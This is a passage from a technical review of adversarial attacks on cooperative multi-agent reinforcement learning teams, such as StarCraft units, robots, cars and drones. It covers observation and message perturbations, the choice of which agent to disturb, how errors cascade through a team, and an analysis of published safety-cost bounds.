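In their 2020 experiment on 2s3z, Lin and colleagues perturbed the observations of one Stalker in a team trained with QMIX. They first trained a separate agent to find which actions by that Stalker would reduce the team's reward most. They then searched for a perturbation that would make the Stalker choose those actions.

Because Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker directly, their results separate the harm from its wrong actions from the difficulty of inducing them.

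| What the Stalker does | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its policy on true observations | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Takes random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action with the lowest team score | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Takes the action it scores lowest itself | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Takes the learned harmful actions, under direct control | 9.35 | 0% |
| Follows its policy on perturbed observations | 9.38 | 0% |

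The paper's abstract gives the undisturbed win rate as 98.9%, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The two rules that pick a lowest-scoring action should give almost the same result, because QMIX ranks an agent's actions in the same order by the agent's score and by the team's.

Perturbing the observations reduced the reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 for direct control, so the Stalker's own policy did almost nothing to limit the attack at an average $\ell_1$ size of 8.3. At smaller budgets the policy did limit the attack somewhat, and the actions that would hurt the team most were not the easiest to induce. When the attack altered features in fixed steps of 0.1, the team still won 81% of battles if the attack aimed for the learned harmful actions, but only 2% if it aimed for the action the Stalker scored lowest.

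Random actions alone reduced the reward by 8.9 points, or 84% of the loss under the best attack. So most of the harm came from the team losing a working Stalker, and only a little from the attacker's skill in choosing the Stalker's mistakes. Replays of the battles support this. Under the learned harmful actions, the Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were nearly beaten, then moved towards the enemy, so the team fought four against five for most of the battle.

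Lin and colleagues hypothesized that cooperation, which makes a team strong, also makes it more vulnerable to the failure of one member. Their result fits that hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the team simply needed all five units to win. A run with the Stalker removed would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

A rough calculation suggests how much one missing unit could weaken a team. Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat between forces that shoot at a distance, assumes that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. A side's strength then grows with the square of its numbers. If four units fight five equal ones, their strengths are 16 and 25, so the four lose and the enemy has $\sqrt{25-16} = 3$ units left. To win, each of the four would have to destroy units more than 1.56 times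 as fast as each enemy does.

The model fits Zealots poorly, since they have to reach a target before they can hit it, and a trained team fights better than the game's scripted opponent. But the model shows that losing one unit could decide this battle even if the other four coordinated perfectly.

Some observations suggest that a compromised unit does more harm than a missing one. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw the compromised Stalker lure teammates away. Zhao and colleagues describe a replay in which one Marine acted at random and a working teammate also stopped acting sensibly. Neither paper reports how often this happened. The gap of 1.75 points between random and learned harmful actions does not show whether a compromised unit harms its teammates either, because a unit acting at random still hits an enemy now and then, while a hidden one never does. If a team with a compromised Stalker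 did worse than a team without that Stalker, the difference would measure the harm it does to its teammates.

### How much depends on which agent is disturbed

Lin and colleagues chose in advance which agent to attack, a Stalker. Later attacks choose the target again at each step. The extra harm these attacks do gives some idea of how unequal the roles in a team are.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attacked teams of agents trained with MADDPG to move a simulated robot, where each agent controls a leg or a joint. Their attack, c-MBA, uses a learned model of the robot's motion to find the perturbation that brings the next state closest to a failure, such as coming to a halt. A second network learns which agent to disturb.

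On HalfCheetah, a running robot with six agents for its six joints, an attack that learned which agent to disturb, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.05, reduced the team's reward by 80% more than choosing an agent at random at each step, 35% more than a greedy choice and 33% more than disturbing one fixed agent. On Ant, a four-legged robot with one agent per leg, its advantage reached 267% over a random choice and 486% over a greedy choice. These percentages compare the damage done by different attacks and don't measure the share of its reward that the team lost.

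At each step, the greedy rule tries every agent and attacks the one whose perturbation brings the predicted next state closest to failure. On Ant it did less harm than choosing at random, so the agent that can cause the biggest immediate disturbance is not necessarily the one whose errors do the most harm over an episode. In most cases, random and greedy switching did less harm than attacking the most damaging single agent throughout. Perhaps a robot recovers more easily when the failing leg changes than when the same leg keeps failing, though Pham and colleagues did not test this.

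In the StarCraft experiments by Zhou and Liu, a different agent could also be disturbed at each step, and no observation feature could change by more than 0.1. The win rates below are for QMIX teams with one agent disturbed at a time.

| Team | No disturbance | Random agent, random noise | Random agent, any wrong action | Random agent, harmful action | Chosen agent, harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
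| 8 Marines | 97% | 100% | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 100% | 65% | 87% | 52% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 94% | 65% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 90% | 61% | 48% | 35% |

Random noise had no measurable effect on these teams. In the three mixed teams, choosing which agent to attack did more harm than either method that picked the agent at random. Each figure comes from just 32 battles, so the gap is convincing only for three Stalkers and five Zealots, where a VDN team also fell to 6%, compared with 42% and 52% under the two attacks on random agents. Choosing the agent gave no advantage against the eight Marines, which all do the same job, as one would expect if the harm depends on an agent's role.

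The 52% for two Stalkers and three Zealots can also be compared with Lin and colleagues' 0%, because the battle and the algorithm are the same. The overall size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference, since a limit of 0.1 per feature allows a larger $\ell_1$ change than Lin and colleagues used on average. But they could concentrate the change in a few features, and they made the same Stalker act wrongly for the entire battle. A unit that hides for the whole battle hurts its team far more than one that wastes a shot and then recovers.

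Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, tested larger teams, again with QMIX. Their attack, AdapAM, has no access to the agents' networks. It trains imitations of the agents, learns which agent to disturb and which action to push it towards, and uses the imitations to compute the perturbation. They compared AdapAM with Lin and colleagues' method, which they ran themselves on a fixed agent, and with a method that directly controls a fixed agent's actions.

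| Team | Agents | No disturbance | Fixed agent, perturbed | Fixed agent, controlled directly | Agent chosen at each step, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 9 | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 Marines | 8 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 24 | 100% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 27 | 94% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Perturbing a well-chosen agent did more damage than fully controlling a fixed one. The choice of agent may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also choose harmful actions differently. AdapAM did this damage without larger perturbations. Its largest change to a feature was between 0.12 and 0.19 in these battles, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for the attack on a fixed agent.

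The two largest teams still won some battles, so having more agents seems to help, but much less than a separable reward would predict. One Marine is 3.7% of a 27-Marine team, yet the average reward fell by 28%, from 19.24 to 13.87. That team starts with three fewer units than its opponent and has to fight better just to stay even, so it has little room for mistakes.

The eight Marines won 84% of their battles in Zhou and Liu's test but none in Chen and colleagues', although the perturbations were of similar size (capped at 0.1 in the first and measured at 0.12 in the second). A likely reason is that the attacks differ in how reliably they change an action. Zhou and Liu take a single step along the network's gradient, which may not produce the action they want, while Chen and colleagues search until they find a perturbation that works. If so, the 84% reflects how hard it was to mislead a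 Marine more than how well the team coped with a misled one. That would also weaken the argument that interchangeability makes units safe.

These experiments don't show what makes an agent important. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using teams of dozens of agents and adversaries that take full control of an agent's actions instead of falsifying its observations. They estimated how much the value of the game would fall if an adversary took over each agent in turn. In a battle between two armies of 64, the agents nearest the enemy mattered most. In a fleet of 100 taxis spread over a grid, the taxis near the centre, where most passengers ask for rides, mattered most.

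The number of teammates an agent could see was a poor guide to how much its wrong actions hurt the team, because an agent in the middle of the crowd has many neighbours but does little of the fighting. With 18 adversaries in an army of 144, the average reward was 731 when the researchers picked the adversaries at random, 693 when they picked the agents with the most neighbours, and 505 when they used their own estimates of the harm each agent could do.

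Li and colleagues mapped the agents' importance at the start of each episode. In a battle, the front line moves and units die, so the agent whose mistakes hurt the team most at the start may matter much less a few steps later.

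## When agents no longer see the same situation

An agent often has to match its action to what its teammates are about to do. If the agents observe different things, the team can fail even though each agent responds sensibly to what it observes. In focus fire, for example, the agents must agree on which enemy is weakest.

### Two Stalkers and two damaged Zealots

Suppose the left Zealot has 0.50 of its full health and the right one has 0.58, and two Stalkers each attack whichever looks weaker. One Stalker reads both values correctly and attacks the left Zealot. The other reads 0.55 and 0.53, each off by 0.05, so it attacks the right one.

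We can see the effect of this by assuming that each Stalker removes 0.10 of a health bar per second and moves to the other Zealot once its target dies.

| What the Stalkers observe | First targets | Left Zealot dies | Right Zealot dies | Total time the Zealots survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read correctly | Both left | 2.5 s | 5.4 s | 7.9 s |
| Both have the same false reading | Both right | 5.4 s | 2.9 s | 8.3 s |
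| One has the false reading | One each | 5.0 s | 5.4 s | 10.4 s |

The battle lasts 5.4 seconds in every case, but the Zealots have more time to hit back when the Stalkers split up. They gain 0.4 seconds in total when both Stalkers have the same error, and 2.5 seconds when only one does and the two disagree. Repairing just one of two identically faulty sensors would therefore make this team perform worse.

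The disagreement also tends to last. While the Stalkers attack different Zealots, both Zealots lose health at the same rate, so the true difference stays at 0.08, and a constant sensor error keeps the Stalkers on different targets until one Zealot dies. If they attack the same Zealot instead, its health drops below the other's and both Stalkers have more reason to keep attacking it.

Random noise gives a similar result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each health reading, each Stalker picks the wrong Zealot 13% of the time. If the two Stalkers' errors are independent and each keeps its first choice, they attack different Zealots 22% of the time, and the Zealots survive an extra 0.57 seconds on average. If both Stalkers receive exactly the same noise, they always attack the same Zealot, and the Zealots survive an extra 0.05 seconds on average. Most of the delay therefore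 comes from the errors being independent, although independence would protect a team that needs only a majority to act correctly.

In real battles, teammates may also become uncertain at the same moments. Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, added independent noise to each agent's observations and measured how much its action scores changed at each step. In a battle of five units against six, the correlation between two agents' changes was 0.31 if they had similar observations and 0.08 otherwise. With eight units against nine, it was 0.35 and 0.27. These correlations compare the size of the changes, not their direction, so they don't show that the agents made the same mistake. They are compatible with the two Stalkers' problem, where both face a close choice at once and their errors lead them to choose differently.

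### Perturbations that create disagreement

An adversary can create disagreement among agents without knowing anything about their policies. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes only that the adversary can record and perturb the observations of deployed agents. The adversary never sees their actions, rewards or network weights, and has no access to the training environment.

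Their Align attack starts by training a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. The average prediction error measures how far the team's observations conflict:

$$J(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \big\rVert^2 .$$

The attack then follows the gradient of $J$ to find perturbations that maximize this error, each within an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$. Each perturbation affects the error in two ways, by changing the observation that the network has to predict and the information it uses to predict the other observations.

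Their second attack, Hadamard, needs no recordings. If two agents observe the coordinates of the same target, it can shift one reading by $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ and the other by $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, which are perpendicular. For longer observations, it takes the directions from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to one another.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks from three benchmarks. Ten tasks involved collecting food on a grid, six involved robots fetching shelves in a warehouse, and six were StarCraft battles with up to 27 agents. They compared the attacks with the most harmful of four kinds of random noise and with an attack that had full access to the policies.

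Align worked consistently in all six StarCraft battles, but Hadamard did little or no better than random noise in several of them. Both attacks were effective in the food and warehouse tasks. They did much more damage when every agent had to surround the food to collect it. On one small grid, with a limit of 0.25, Align made episodes 189% longer under this rule and 76% longer without it. This fits the idea that conflicting views cause the harm, but a task that needs every agent would also suffer more from any other kind of mistake.

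Disagreement may not explain all of the gain over random noise. Hadamard shifts a feature by the full $\epsilon$, while uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ shifts it by half that on average. For the observation lengths in these tasks, the $\ell_2$ norm of the Hadamard perturbation is about 1.3 to 1.6 times that of uniform noise. Vectors of random signs are also nearly perpendicular to each other when they have many features. A better control would shift the same features by the full $\epsilon$ in random directions, but none of the four kinds of noise does this.

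Align is easier to carry out than attacks that imitate the agents because it needs less information. It uses only the agents' observations, and 1,000 recorded steps were enough for a strong attack. Imitating the agents requires either a record of both their observations and their actions or the chance to query their policies. It is less clear whether Align does more damage than an attack based on a good imitation.

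### Agents that see different places

The two Stalkers disagree about an enemy that both can see, but a warehouse robot may see only the nine squares around it, so its view hardly overlaps with those of its teammates. Their observations can still be related. If one robot has just turned into an aisle, another near the far end is more likely to meet it soon. Andam and colleagues describe such shared expectations as common beliefs, and Align is designed to disturb them by making the observations hard to predict from one another.

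Memory helps with this prediction because a teammate's earlier observations may be more informative about the present than its current one. Recurrent networks gave the strongest Align attacks overall, by a particularly large margin in the warehouse. But when the robots could see only nine squares, Hadamard did more damage than Align. The difference shrank as the robots' view widened, presumably because the prediction network had more information to learn from.

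Andam and colleagues also used the prediction error to choose which agents to disturb. They picked those whose observations the network predicted best, because they expected these agents to coordinate most closely. Compared with choosing agents at random, this increased the Hadamard attack's damage by an average of 11.5 percentage points in the food tasks and about 6 in each of the other benchmarks. In a few settings it slightly reduced the damage, so overlap between observations is only a rough guide to which agents depend on each other.

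### How messages carry an error

Agents that communicate usually compute their messages from their observations. A faulty sensor can therefore produce a false message even if the communication channel works perfectly. The effect on the team depends on how each receiver combines the messages it gets.

Suppose each of $n$ agents receives the average of all the messages, and sender $k$'s message is wrong by $\Delta$. Everyone then receives

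$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j + \Delta\Big) = \bar{m} + \frac{\Delta}{n} .$$

When a team of five averages its messages, an error of 0.10 in one agent's message reaches every agent as an error of 0.02. This shared error does no harm at that step if it is too small to change any action, but if it is large enough, several agents may change their actions together. A network that adds the messages instead of averaging them passes the full error to every receiver.

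In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed this dilution in systems that combine the views of several drones or self-driving cars to detect objects. A single false message did less damage as the number of honest senders increased, but several attackers could do more damage by coordinating their messages. Because the messages fed an object detector rather than a reinforcement learning policy, the results are evidence of how errors combine but don't measure lost return.

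Attention replaces the equal weights of an average with learned ones. In the form given by Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, receiver $i$ computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\phi\, q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{x} \exp(\phi\, q_i \cdot k_x)}, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The receiver supplies the query $q_i$, and the sender supplies the key $k_j$ and the content $v_j$. The factor $\phi$ scales the scores. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) describes the same use of queries in TarMAC, a widely used communication method.

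An error $\Delta$ in sender $k$'s content reaches receiver $i$ as $\alpha_{ik}\Delta$. If five senders have equal scores, each weight is 0.2. If one sender's score is 3 higher than the others', its weight rises to 0.83, so most of its error reaches the receiver. A false observation can also change the sender's key and so increase the weight of the message that contains the error.

Attention can also bring back the disagreement that averaging removes, because each receiver has its own weights. Suppose five agents report how much healthier the right Zealot is than the left one. Four report 0.08 and the fifth reports −0.02. The average is 0.06, so everyone attacks left. Under attention, a Stalker that gives the fifth report a weight of 0.83 gets about −0.003 and attacks right. Another Stalker that gives it a weight of 0.04 gets 0.076 and attacks left.

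Averaging messages instead of using attention can reduce performance when the messages are accurate. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compared the two in StarCraft teams whose agents relayed messages to one another over one or more rounds. Attention was consistently better in the hardest battle. In two easier battles, attention was better when the agents had only one round, but averaging did about as well once they had enough rounds.

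### One agent receives false messages

*Finding the Weakest Link* studied the case where one agent at a time receives altered messages while the rest of the team receives accurate ones. The attacker knows the agents' networks and computes how strongly each incoming message affects a loss that measures expected harm. It uses the size of this effect to choose which messages to alter, which agent to target and when to attack.

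The experiments compared agents that shared their full observations with agents that used Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), which learned when to send each of four possible messages, encoded as pairs of 1s and −1s. An altered message could differ from the original by at most 1 in $\ell_2$ distance. The table shows average rewards before and after an attack on about 75% of the steps. The attack used the loss that pushes the receiver towards the action it scores lowest.

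| Task | Maximum agents | Shared observations, before | Shared observations, attacked | RIAL, before | RIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3 | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Hunting prey on a grid | 3 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Hunting prey with diagonal moves | 3 | 35.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Road traffic, one junction | 5 | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Road traffic, four junctions | 20 | −28.2 | −177.6 | −25.8 | −26.1 |

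When agents shared observations, the average number of collisions at the four junctions rose from 0.14 to 14. The cars could see only a limited distance, and one car that moved when the others expected it to stop was enough to cause a crash.

Timing mattered more than how often the attack changed an action. Two simpler attacks altered messages in the same way but used different rules to choose which receiver to attack and when. At the four junctions, one changed the receiver's action in every attacked step but lowered the reward only to −29.2. The other changed it in 96% of attacked steps but attacked when the receiver's best and worst actions differed most in score, and the reward fell to −261.1.

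Choosing messages by their estimated effect did at least as well as choosing them at random in 29 of 30 scenarios, counting those where the difference was not statistically significant. The full set of methods improved the attack in half of the scenarios.

Some attacks helped the team. In the navigation task with shared observations, attacking about 25% of steps raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98. *Finding the Weakest Link* attributes such gains to policies that settled on a local optimum, where a forced change can lead to a higher reward. Such policies also make it harder to choose harmful actions, because the attack relies on the agents' own scores being accurate.

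RIAL was much harder to attack, perhaps because it uses a small set of messages. Its closest messages are 2 apart, so a perturbation of 1 can move a message at most halfway to another. If the receiver rounded each message to the nearest valid one, it would remove any smaller perturbation, and an attacker would have to replace the message entirely. *Finding the Weakest Link* suggests this defence but leaves it for future work.

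The RIAL agents may also have made little use of their messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends removing, delaying and corrupting messages to find out how much a team depends on communication. *Latent Telepathy* (2026) reports a test of this kind on robots that used messages to choose their routes. Their route score was 1.000 with intact messages and fell to between 0.41 and 0.56 with blank messages, noise or real messages from another environment. Two exceptions had learned to look on their own and change route without messages.

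### When teammates can correct one another

Communication helps most directly when agents observe the same thing with different errors. If the two Stalkers exchange their noisy readings and both use the average, they never split, and they pick the wrong Zealot only 5% of the time. The average extra time falls from 0.57 seconds to 0.02. Most of this improvement comes from using the same numbers, because even a shared reading with the original amount of noise would add only 0.05 seconds.

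SIGMA groups agents with similar observations and averages their internal representations within each group. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, it won 66% of battles with five units against six and 94% with eight against nine, compared with 12% and 16% for QMIX. Li points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the agents in a group share.

If the features keep the benchmark's usual range of −1 to 1, averaging alone cannot explain those results. Averaging eight independent readings would reduce the noise only from 5 to about 1.8, which is still larger than the signal. Li also trained the agents under this noise, so they could learn to rely on whatever information remained useful.

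A receiver with relevant information of its own can do more than average. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, give the example of an agent that hears that a target is at a certain location but has already searched there and found nothing. In their method, ADMAC, the agent scores its actions using its own history $h_i$, then adds a contribution from each message:

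$$v_i = f_{\text{own}}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\, f_{\text{message}}(o_i, m_j), \qquad 0 \le w_{ij} \le 1 .$$

A separate network sets the weight $w_{ij}$ after comparing the message with the agent's observation and history. Yu and colleagues trained it on a mixture of original, random and deliberately harmful messages, and counted a message as reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely choose without interference. They report better performance than three alternatives, including TarMAC, under four kinds of attack. One alternative followed the consensus of the messages, an approach that can work when fewer than half are harmful and allows formal guarantees.

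Agents' own observations protect them better against random errors in messages than against deliberate ones. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) altered bits in the messages between robots hunting a moving target. When the robots could also see a nearby target, flipping random bits had almost no effect on their reward, but an adversary that learned which bits to flip still reduced their reward.

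ADMAC assumes that the receiver's own observations are accurate. If they are wrong, the receiver may reject a true message because it conflicts with a false reading. Small errors are also harder to detect than a report of a target in an empty place. If one Stalker reads a Zealot's health as 0.50 and another reports 0.55, neither can tell which value is right. They can still focus fire without knowing, as long as both use the same value.

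## How the damage grows with time and with the number of agents disturbed

If an observation error makes one agent misdirect a shot, the team can lose far more than that shot, because teammates with accurate observations may then make mistakes of their own. They may also compensate for the first mistake.

### One mistake leads to another

The problem is well known in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, the policy may receive observations that never occurred in the expert's demonstrations, which leads to more mistakes. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a standard remedy called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reached, and retrains the policy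 on those actions.

Reinforcement learning agents train on the states that their own actions produce, so they get some practice at recovering from ordinary mistakes. But if every sensor worked during training, they had little practice with a teammate that acts on false readings. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason why trained teams are brittle, because when coordination partly fails, agents may face patterns of interaction that were rare in training.

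How much this matters depends on how quickly a team recovers. Suppose a team that is on course has a 1% chance of going off course at each step. The expected time off course over 100 steps is as follows.

| Chance of recovering at each step | Expected steps off course |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 0% | 37 |

The error rate is the same in every row, but some systems behave worse than this model because the error keeps growing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in certain control problems, the gap between two runs grows by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a limit.

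In a battle, an early setback grows even if the other units fight perfectly. In the earlier Lanchester calculation, a deficit of one unit grew to three. Mistakes by teammates add to the deficit.

Two StarCraft studies describe such mistakes. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), a misbehaving unit advanced, and two teammates at half health fell back while shooting, as if help were on the way. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one unit hid behind its team, which changed the other units' decisions, and the team lost. In both studies, an adversary controlled the unit completely, so its actions were probably more harmful than those a small observation error would cause.

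*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) trained an adversary to use one agent's behaviour to push its teammates towards harmful actions. The attack worked in simulation and on real robot swarms, so teammates with intact policies can take harmful actions just by reacting to one agent's behaviour.

A faulty agent can also take away something its teammates depend on. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of three predators chasing a prey, where one predator relays messages between the other two. When the relaying predator fails, the two healthy ones lose contact with each other.

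### Tracing a disturbance from agent to agent

The same wrong action can spread at one moment and fade at another. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, looked for the difference in the critics' estimates of each agent's future reward. If agent $j$ changes its action by $\delta$, the estimated cost to agent $i$ changes by about

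$$\Delta L_i \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $g$ is the slope of that cost with respect to $j$'s action and $H$ is its curvature. Take an action that is a single number, a slope of 1 and a deviation of 0.5. The slope alone adds 0.5 to the cost. A curvature of 2 raises this to 0.75, while a curvature of −2 lowers it to 0.25. Positive curvature therefore amplifies the deviation, and negative curvature dampens it.

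To test this, Shefin and colleagues replaced one agent's action with a harmful one at two moments in the same episode, one when the agent's influence on a chosen teammate was strong and amplifying, and one when it was weak and not amplifying. They then measured how long policies stayed unstable, meaning unusually sensitive to small changes in their observations.

In a task where three or five agents spread out to cover landmarks, the amplifying moment caused longer instability in 71% to 82% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. In a three-against-three StarCraft battle, it did so in only 55% to 60%. The team's reward separated the two moments less well, at 48% to 62%.

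Sometimes an agent that Shefin and colleagues had not disturbed became unstable first. In one run with five agents, they disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 crossed its alarm threshold first, at step 7, while agent 3's signal stayed fairly low. Depending on the task and the training algorithm, the alarm alone failed to identify the disturbed agent in 1% to 16% of episodes.

These experiments disturbed actions instead of observations and assumed a single source of failure. They show that sensitivity spreads through a team, but they don't measure how many wrong actions result, because a policy can be unstable without choosing a wrong action.

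### How teammates compensate

If one of two robots carrying a tray raises its side by 2 cm, the other can keep the tray level by doing the same. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong prove a general version of this for teams that must keep a safety cost below a limit while they maximise reward. When a team is exactly at its limit and the unperturbed agents can influence the cost, they can cancel the increase caused by a compromised agent by changing their actions slightly. The cancellation is exact only for very small deviations.

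The proof shows that a compensating response exists, but not that trained agents will find it. It assumes the unperturbed agents choose their best response to the compromised agent's new action. Trained policies are fixed, and all agents act at the same time, so an agent can respond only after the effects of an error appear in its own observations.

Zhu and colleagues looked for compensation among six simulated vehicles at a crossroads. As safety costs rose, the unperturbed vehicles changed their actions more from one step to the next. The attack's model also predicted these changes more accurately when it included compensation. This evidence is indirect, because the vehicles could equally have changed their actions more because they were in unfamiliar situations, and the experiment did not measure how much the changes reduced the cost.

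*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes StarCraft teammates that respond to an attack on one unit by healing it or moving to guard it at the next step. Teams that train against attacks on one agent at a time can learn to counter them this way. They failed when the attack then moved on to the units that had come to help, so compensation depends on the helping agents acting reliably.

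Training strongly affects whether teammates compensate. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, after robust training, two low-health units retreated while a healthy teammate advanced to shield them. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, made agents malfunction at critical moments during training. This improved final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft and up to 44.6% in a food-collecting task.

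### More compromised agents

Each additional compromised agent leaves fewer teammates to compensate, but whether the damage accelerates or levels off depends on the task. The table extends the earlier example of five agents with a 5% error rate to teams in which several agents are always wrong, and shows the share of the maximum reward that the team loses.

| Agents always wrong | Each agent earns its own share | All five must be right | A majority must be right |
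|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 24% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| 3 | 62% | 100% | 100% |

When each agent contributes a separate share of the team's reward, the loss grows steadily with the number of agents that fail. If the task requires all five agents to be right, the first failure causes the entire loss. If it requires only a majority, the first failure causes almost no loss, and the loss then grows about tenfold with each further failure.

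Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage for any number of compromised agents. It covers a single disturbed step, after which everyone acts on accurate observations again:

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2 m^2 \epsilon L c \left( p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right) .$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V_c(s)$ | Expected discounted safety cost from state $s$ onwards, without a disturbance |
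| $\tilde V_c(s)$ | The same cost when the first action is based on perturbed observations |
| $m$ | Number of compromised agents |
| $\epsilon$ | Perturbation budget for each of them |
| $L$ | Largest Lipschitz constant of the agents' policies, measured by how much action probability moves |
| $c$ | A limit on how strongly one agent's action can affect the safety cost |
| $p$ | Highest probability, over all joint actions, that the next state is unsafe |
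| $\gamma$ | Discount factor |

The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight of all later steps, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bound therefore covers the case where one wrong action makes every later step unsafe.

Each factor of $m$ comes from a different part of the proof. A perturbation can move at most $L\epsilon$ of one agent's action probability, so $m$ perturbations can move at most $mL\epsilon$ of the probability of the team's joint action. Separately, changing one agent's action can change the expected cost by at most

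$$B = c \left( p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right) ,$$

so changing $m$ actions can change it by at most $mB$. The proof multiplies these two limits and doubles the result.

With $\epsilon = 0.06$, $L = c = 1$, $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 12 for one compromised agent, 48 for two and 107 for three. The bound for three agents combines a probability of 0.18 that at least one agent changes its action with a loss of 297 if all three do.

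This combination is too pessimistic. A changed action adds at most $B$, and the expected number of changed actions is at most $mL\epsilon$, so the expected added cost is at most $mL\epsilon B$. This bound needs no new assumptions, because the proof already treats the agents' actions as independent once the state and their observations are fixed. The bound is 5.9 for one agent, 11.9 for two and 17.8 for three. The square in the original bound comes from the method of proof and doesn't show that damage grows quadratically.

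### Whole episodes

When the disturbance continues for a whole episode, Zhu and colleagues bound the added cost by

$$2 m^2 \epsilon L c \left( \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma m \epsilon L}{(1-\gamma)^2} \right) \left( p_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right) ,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest value of $p$ in any state. The first fraction in the large brackets adds up the one-step bound over all steps. The second allows for drift, since a disturbed team visits different states from an undisturbed one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the average difference between two policies limits how far apart the states they visit can be. Here that difference is at most $mL\epsilon$, and multiplying it by a one-step bound proportional to $m^2\epsilon$ gives a term proportional to $m^3\epsilon^2$.

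| Compromised agents | One-step bound | Whole episode, without drift term | Whole episode, with drift term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,189 | 15,317 |
| 2 | 48 | 4,757 | 117,778 |
| 3 | 107 | 10,703 | 392,151 |

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100. With these illustrative values, all the whole-episode bounds are far above this maximum, and the one-step bound for three agents is slightly above it.

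The cubic term is also avoidable. For a disturbance that lasts $K$ steps, Zhu and colleagues derive another bound that multiplies the one-step bound by $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. It needs no drift term because the one-step bound already holds in every state, including unfamiliar ones. As $K$ grows, the factor approaches 100, which gives the third column of the table.

Drift can still do serious harm in practice. The expected harm from a wrong action includes all its later effects, such as the mistakes teammates then make in unfamiliar states. In these bounds, that harm is part of $c$, which Zhu and colleagues do not estimate for their trained teams. The value of $c$ would be small for a team that compensates well and large for a team in which one mistake leads to others.

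### What the experiments measured

Zhu and colleagues tested perturbations on a simulated task in which six agents control different parts of two robot hands that turn a pair of objects. Each step on which one particular finger moves beyond its permitted range adds 1 to a cost. They trained teams with four algorithms that each limit this cost in a different way. For example, MAPPO-Lag adds a penalty to MAPPO that increases while the cost is above its limit, and MACPO restricts each policy update to changes that it predicts will keep the cost within the limit.

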